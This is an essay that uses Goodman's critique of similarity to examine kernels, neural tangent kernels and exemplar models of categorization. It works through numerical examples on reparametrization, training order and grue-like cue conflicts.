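If two things are similar whenever they share a property, then everything is similar to everything, because any two things share some property. If they have to share all their properties, nothing is similar to anything else. Goodman shows that counting shared properties fails too. If a property is just a class of things, every pair is equally alike, because in a universe of n things any two belong together to exactly 2^(n−2) classes. With three things, for example, any two share the class of just those two and the class of all three.

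A kernel regression learner that gives every property equal weight could measure the similarity of x and x′ by K(x, x′), the number of classes that contain both. This is a valid kernel, with one feature for each class. Its value is the same for any two different things and twice as large for a thing compared with itself. The learner can therefore memorize its m training examples, but its prediction for every new thing is the sum of the training labels divided by m + 1. With labels of +1, +1 and −1, that prediction is 0.25.

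Goodman objects to counting only the important properties, because importance changes with the context. At an airport, a spectator may compare bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water with a drop of red dye. The first two look alike, but a thirsty person should group the first with the third.

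Goodman thinks the word "similar" adds nothing once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, since two things that are similar in being red are both red. By the same reasoning, he argues that the principle that the future will be like the past rules nothing out, because whatever value the next measurement in an experiment takes, it will lie on some curve that passes through all the earlier ones. He suspects that our standards of similarity come from our habits of prediction, and not the reverse.

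### How comparison can supply the respects

In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) accept that a claim of similarity must specify the respects in which two things are similar, but they argue that the process of comparison largely determines those respects. People first match up the parts of the two things, and a shared feature then counts for more when it belongs to corresponding parts. For example, two people in striped shirts seem more alike than one person in a striped shirt and another in striped trousers.

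They also think Goodman overlooks how people combine many respects into one judgement. If two things are alike in many known ways, we can expect them to be alike in some unknown ways too, but a single named property wouldn't justify that expectation. The rule for combining respects is therefore part of the explanation.

A kernel specifies everything Goodman asks for. The entries of the feature vector are the respects in which things are compared, their scales set the weights, and the dot product combines them. We can describe each of his glasses by its look (+1 for colourless, −1 for red) and by whether it is safe to drink (+1 or −1), and use the kernel of the two-cue model. With a = 2 for look and b = 1 for safety, the similarity of the water is 3 to the acid and −3 to the dyed water. Swapping a and b reverses the two numbers. The features and weights fully determine these similarities,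 as Goodman could fairly point out, but this is no objection to a kernel, because they are part of its definition.

However, people's similarity judgements do not follow a fixed kernel. Medin and colleagues describe an experiment by Amos Tversky in which people chose the country most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. The explanation is that Poland, then communist, drew attention to political systems, while Norway drew attention to geography. A fixed kernel would rank Sweden and Hungary the same way in both cases. A kernel is also symmetric, but people rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea.

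Some of this flexibility reappears when a model learns, because a symmetric similarity can have asymmetric effects. Suppose K(x, x) = 4, K(x′, x′) = 1 and K(x, x′) = 1. A small training step on x that raises the output at x also raises the output at x′, by a quarter as much. A small step on x′ that raises the output at x′ raises the output at x by the same amount.

### Exemplar models of human categorization

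Psychologists had models of this general form long before anyone studied tangent kernels. In an exemplar model, a person remembers individual examples of each category and classifies a new item by its similarity to them. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model measures similarity by

k(x, y) = exp(−Σᵢ αᵢ|xᵢ − yᵢ|^p)

where the xᵢ are perceived qualities such as size or angle, αᵢ is the attention paid to each, and p is usually 1 or 2. In the basic model, the probability of choosing category A is the total similarity to the remembered members of A, divided by the total similarity to all remembered examples.

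The exponential comes from Roger Shepard's law of generalization, by which a learned response carries over less to new stimuli as their psychological distance grows. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) showed that similarity measures based on this law can be written as dot products of feature vectors that represent each stimulus by its similarity to all the others. Exemplar models therefore add up kernel values over stored examples, as kernel machines do. With p = 2, the kernel is Gaussian. ALCOVE, a later exemplar model that also learns how much weight to give each example, is a form of kernel logistic regression.

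The attention weights make the parallel with networks closer. Early researchers hoped to predict people's mistakes in sorting stimuli into categories from how often they confused the individual stimuli. The predictions were poor when the stimuli's qualities were easy to separate, and Nosofsky got a better fit by letting attention to those qualities differ between the two tasks. In effect, people use a different kernel for each task. The adjustable matrix in a recursive feature machine works much like Nosofsky's attention weights, so the closest parallel is with kernels that change during learning.

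In *Does Cognitive Science Need Kernels?* (2009), Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann argue that theoretical results about kernel methods may apply to human category learning. One concerns overfitting. If two examples have a similarity of 0.99 and opposite labels, a kernel machine must give them weights of 100 and −100 to fit both. Any learner of this form, human or artificial, must limit such weights to do well on new cases.

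The parallel does not show that people and networks find the same things similar. Even two models with the same kernel and the same stored examples can classify a new item differently. Suppose category A has one example at position 0 on a line, category B has one at position 1, and the kernel is exp(−d²) for distance d. For a new item at position 3, the context model chooses B with probability 99.3%, because the item's similarity to B's example, though tiny, is far larger than its similarity to A's. ALCOVE, with equal and opposite weights of 1 on the examples, uses the small difference between the two similarities and chooses B with probability 50.5%.

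A good fit also doesn't show that people classify by remembering cases. In *Exemplar-based accounts of "multiple-system" phenomena in perceptual categorization*, Nosofsky and Johansen found that an exemplar model could reproduce many patterns that other researchers had attributed to rules or to an average member of the category. This counts in the model's favor, but it also means that we can't use those patterns to determine which mechanism people use. *The role of similarity in categorization* concludes that similarity is constrained enough to explain many categories at least in part.

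### A definite similarity that depends on many choices

For a network with given weights, the tangent kernel assigns a definite number to every pair of inputs, so Goodman's complaint that similarity is vague does not apply to it. But that number depends on several choices that the training cases do not determine.

One is how the designer writes down the parameters. Suppose the designer replaces the parameters θ by new ones, ψ, which are smooth functions of θ and can be converted back. Let J be the table of derivatives of ψ with respect to θ. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, set out how gradients transform under such a change. Their rule implies that the tangent kernel becomes

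K_ψ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)ᵀ (JᵀJ)⁻¹ ∇f(x′)

where the gradients are still those with respect to θ. The network can compute the same functions as before, but the similarities between inputs are different unless JᵀJ is the identity matrix.

The model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 0.1, can be trained by gradient flow on the single example (2, 1) with label 1, using either the weights or their logarithms as the parameters. With the logarithms, the factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ multiplies each cue's part of the kernel by the square of its current weight, so the kernel changes during training.

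| Parameters | Learned function | Output on (2, 1) | Output on (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.38x₁ + 0.24x₂ | 1 | −0.10 |
| Logarithms of the weights | 0.42x₁ + 0.16x₂ | 1 | +0.10 |

Both models started from the same function and fit the same example, but they put the new case in different classes. Designers make changes like this for practical reasons. Weight normalization, for example, separates the length of a weight vector from its direction to make training easier.

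A change of notation arguably shouldn't affect what a model learns, and Kristiadi and colleagues show that it need not if the training method keeps track of a metric, a table G that defines distances between parameter settings. The similarity is then ∇f(x)ᵀG⁻¹∇f(x′), which stays the same under any change of parameters as long as G changes accordingly. But someone still has to choose G. Plain gradient descent uses the identity matrix in whichever parameters the designer started with, and Adam in effect uses a different matrix.

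The natural gradient is a training method that derives G from how the parameters affect the model's outputs. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) proves that it is unaffected by reparametrization, which makes it the best candidate for a similarity free of arbitrary choices. In the two-cue model, if we compute G from all four combinations of the cues, the similarity is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′ whatever a and b are. This removes the arbitrary preference, but the output on the conflicting case is 0, so the model gives no answer there. If we compute G from the two training inputs alone, it has no inverse, and using a pseudo-inverse brings back the outputs of +0.6 and −0.6.

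The kernel also depends on the starting weights. *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (2025) gives an example of two linear networks that both return their input unchanged. One network halves the second coordinate in its first layer and doubles it in the next. The other does the same to the first coordinate, and also swaps the coordinates and swaps them back. The two networks have different tangent kernels, even though they have the same value of a measure of balance between layers that gradient flow keeps constant. This measure and the function a network currently computes therefore do not determine its kernel.

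The labels shape the kernel through feature learning, and the order of the examples can matter too. Imagine a model with one weight w, starting at 0, and two training examples with label 1. Its outputs on them are

h_A(w) = w² + w(1 − w²)/2

h_B(w) = w² − w(1 − w²)/2

Training on A first raises w to 1, and training on B first lowers it to −1. The model fits both A and B at either value, so training on the second doesn't change w. If the output on a new input is w, that output is +1 or −1 depending only on the order. This couldn't happen with a constant kernel and the squared loss, because any order that reaches a perfect fit reaches the one closest to the starting weights.

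So a trained network extends a concept in a definite way, but the training cases alone do not determine which way. Goodman made a similar point about words, using an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* explains. A thing is "grue" if someone observes it before a certain time t and finds it green, or if no one observes it before t and it is blue. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support both the prediction that later emeralds will be green and the prediction that they will be blue.

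Goodman's puzzle has the same form as the two-cue example. Let x₁ be +1 for green and −1 for blue, and let x₂ be +1 for grue and −1 for bleen. The cues agree in every case before t, and a green emerald first observed afterwards gives the conflicting case (1, −1). The model classifies this case by green if a is larger than b and by grue if b is larger. Each network therefore gives a definite answer, but the scales of the cues determine that answer, not the emeralds.

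### Asking the kernel about a lion in snow

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* proposes using the kernel, which scores the similarity of any two inputs, to test whether a trained network will treat a lion in snow as more similar to a husky in snow or to a lion in grass. A reliable answer would help us find mistaken generalizations before they cause trouble.

The authors doubt that we can yet learn much about alignment from the theory. In the comments on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, one of them also describes a failed test. A three-layer ReLU network trained on five points had learned a curve with two odd bumps, and the author checked whether the kernel's prior predicted them. At one bump, the most probable value under the prior was about 3, far above the network's curve. At the other, it was on the wrong side. The author was "deeply confused" and suspected a mistake in the theory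 or the code. In theory, the most probable value is the kernel regression prediction, so the network, its training or the calculation must have failed to meet the theory's conditions.

The question itself also has a problem, because a new picture's label need not match that of the most similar training picture. Suppose lions are labeled +1 and huskies −1, and a kernel adds 0.8 if two pictures have the same background and 0.2 if they show the same animal. These weights are plausible for a kernel that compares pixels, since the background fills most of a picture.

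| Training pictures | Output on a lion in snow |
|---|---|
| Husky in snow, lion in grass | −0.6 |
| Husky in snow, lion in grass, husky in grass | +1 |

With two training pictures, kernel regression classifies the new animal as a husky. Adding a husky in grass changes the classification to lion, although the new picture's similarity is still 0.8 to the husky in snow and only 0.2 to the lion in grass. The weights on the three training pictures, in the order of the table, are 0, +5 and −5. The two pictures in grass show that the animal matters and the background doesn't, so the most similar picture has no influence. A sound test would therefore have to add up the contributions of all the training examples.

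The post's question is about a trained network, but it describes the kernel at the start of training, which does not depend on the labels. Similarities under the final kernel could be different. If training had raised the animal's contribution to 0.9 and lowered the background's to 0.1, the lion in snow would be closer to the lion in grass.

This would tell us more about the network, but it would no longer be a forecast made before training. The final kernel also describes how the next correction would spread, whereas the network's current label depends on all the corrections so far, each made under the kernel at that point in training. Even which picture ranks as more similar can depend on the measure used. Suppose the gradient for the lion in snow has length 1. The husky picture's gradient has length 6 and a dot product of 3 with it, while the lion picture's gradient has length 2 and a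 dot product of 2 with it. The husky picture then has the larger dot product, but the lion picture has the larger cosine, 1 against 0.5, because the cosine ignores length. The dot product is better for measuring how far an equal error on each picture would move the output, and the cosine is better for measuring how closely the gradients point the same way.

### Do networks only match stored cases?

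Domingos's formula suggests that a network only compares new cases with old ones. Domingos argues that, apart from the starting function, both the new input and the training inputs affect the prediction only through kernels. The weights store all the examples superimposed, so the matching takes no longer as the training set grows. This would also help explain why networks often seem to memorize and replay whole training examples. Shahbazi, Raizada and Edelman (2016) argue more generally, in *Similarity, kernels, and the fundamental constraints on cognition*, that similarity is the only principled basis for generalization in any system that learns from experience, and that kernels answer the complaint that similarity is too loose an idea to explain anything.

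A kernel can do any amount of computation before it compares two cases. For addition modulo 29, suppose the kernel K is 1 for two pairs of numbers with the same sum and 0 otherwise. A kernel machine that stores one example of each sum can then answer all 841 possible pairs correctly from 29 stored cases. The machine only matches new pairs to stored ones, but it has to add the numbers in each pair to find a match.

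This makes the word "only" misleading. Hahn and Chater point out in *Similarity and rules* that the intuitive distinction between following a rule and judging by similarity has theoretical difficulties and an unclear relation to the experimental evidence. They distinguish the two by how a mind matches stored information to a new item, so the fact that matching occurs does not show which one the mind is doing. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* defends a weaker view, in which training stores information in gradient features that themselves change. On this view a network can still learn a rule, because the rule can be in the features.

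### Can learned features earn authority?

Goodman's argument treats all properties alike, but many philosophers think that some are more real than others. *Two Conceptions of Similarity* discusses David Lewis's distinction between abundant properties, which can group things arbitrarily, and sparse ones, which make for genuine similarity. A raven and a writing desk both belong to the class of ravens and writing desks, but this doesn't make them alike. If training leads a network to pick out sparse properties, we might be justified in using its kernel to correct our judgements of similarity.

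The strongest evidence that a learned similarity reflects how the data were generated is its success on cases that the training labels did not cover. On the artificial sentences of Laurent and colleagues, the network's learned similarity worked almost perfectly for new cases, while kernels chosen in advance failed. This result would be very unlikely if the learned similarity had nothing to do with how the sentences were generated.

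Goodman grants that if many laboratory methods of measuring the similarity of colours or tones give closely matching results, those results have a good claim to be a standard measure under laboratory conditions. By the same reasoning, if networks with different parametrizations, optimizers and starting weights all learned the same measure of similarity, that measure would have some claim to be a standard for the kind of data they were trained on.

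Success on new cases is good evidence that a kernel has found real structure in its data, but the data can contain several real structures. In the pictures of trucks and planes with a small star in the corner, the star was a real regularity that predicted new cases perfectly. A network and a recursive feature machine both found it, and neither learned to tell a truck from a plane. Lewis's distinction between natural and unnatural properties would exclude grue, but it would not settle whether pictures of birds should count as similar because of the bird or because of the water behind it.

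### A standard outside the model

If a network's own measure of similarity decided the correct way to extend a concept, no network could extend one wrongly. Both versions of the two-cue model would be right about the conflicting case, even though they give it opposite labels. To say that one of them is wrong, we need a standard that is independent of both.

Often there is a standard for what counts as similar. A thirsty person should group Goodman's glasses by whether they are safe to drink, because drinking the acid would be a disaster even though it looks like water. The definition of addition determines which pairs of numbers have the same sum. For pictures of lions and huskies, the standard is what the person who labeled them meant by the labels.

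A sceptic can reply that this only moves the problem to the person, whose intentions also rest on a limited number of examples and instructions. Goodman's argument applies to people too, and they do not judge similarity by a single standard. Medin and colleagues cite a study in which similarity ratings correlated at only −0.588 with the time people took to decide whether two things were the same or different. If both tasks measured a single underlying similarity, the correlation should have been stronger.

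The reply shows that the outside standard can be incomplete, but not that it's missing. Medin and colleagues find that human judgements of similarity vary but are systematic, which is why people usually understand each other when they call two things similar without saying how. A person who labels photographs of lions and huskies may never have considered a stone statue of a lion in the snow. If the purpose is to count living animals, the statue is not a lion. If the purpose is to collect pictures of lions, the statue probably counts as one. When neither the labels nor the purpose settles a case, the network will still give a definite answer, but there is no standard by which that answer could be wrong.
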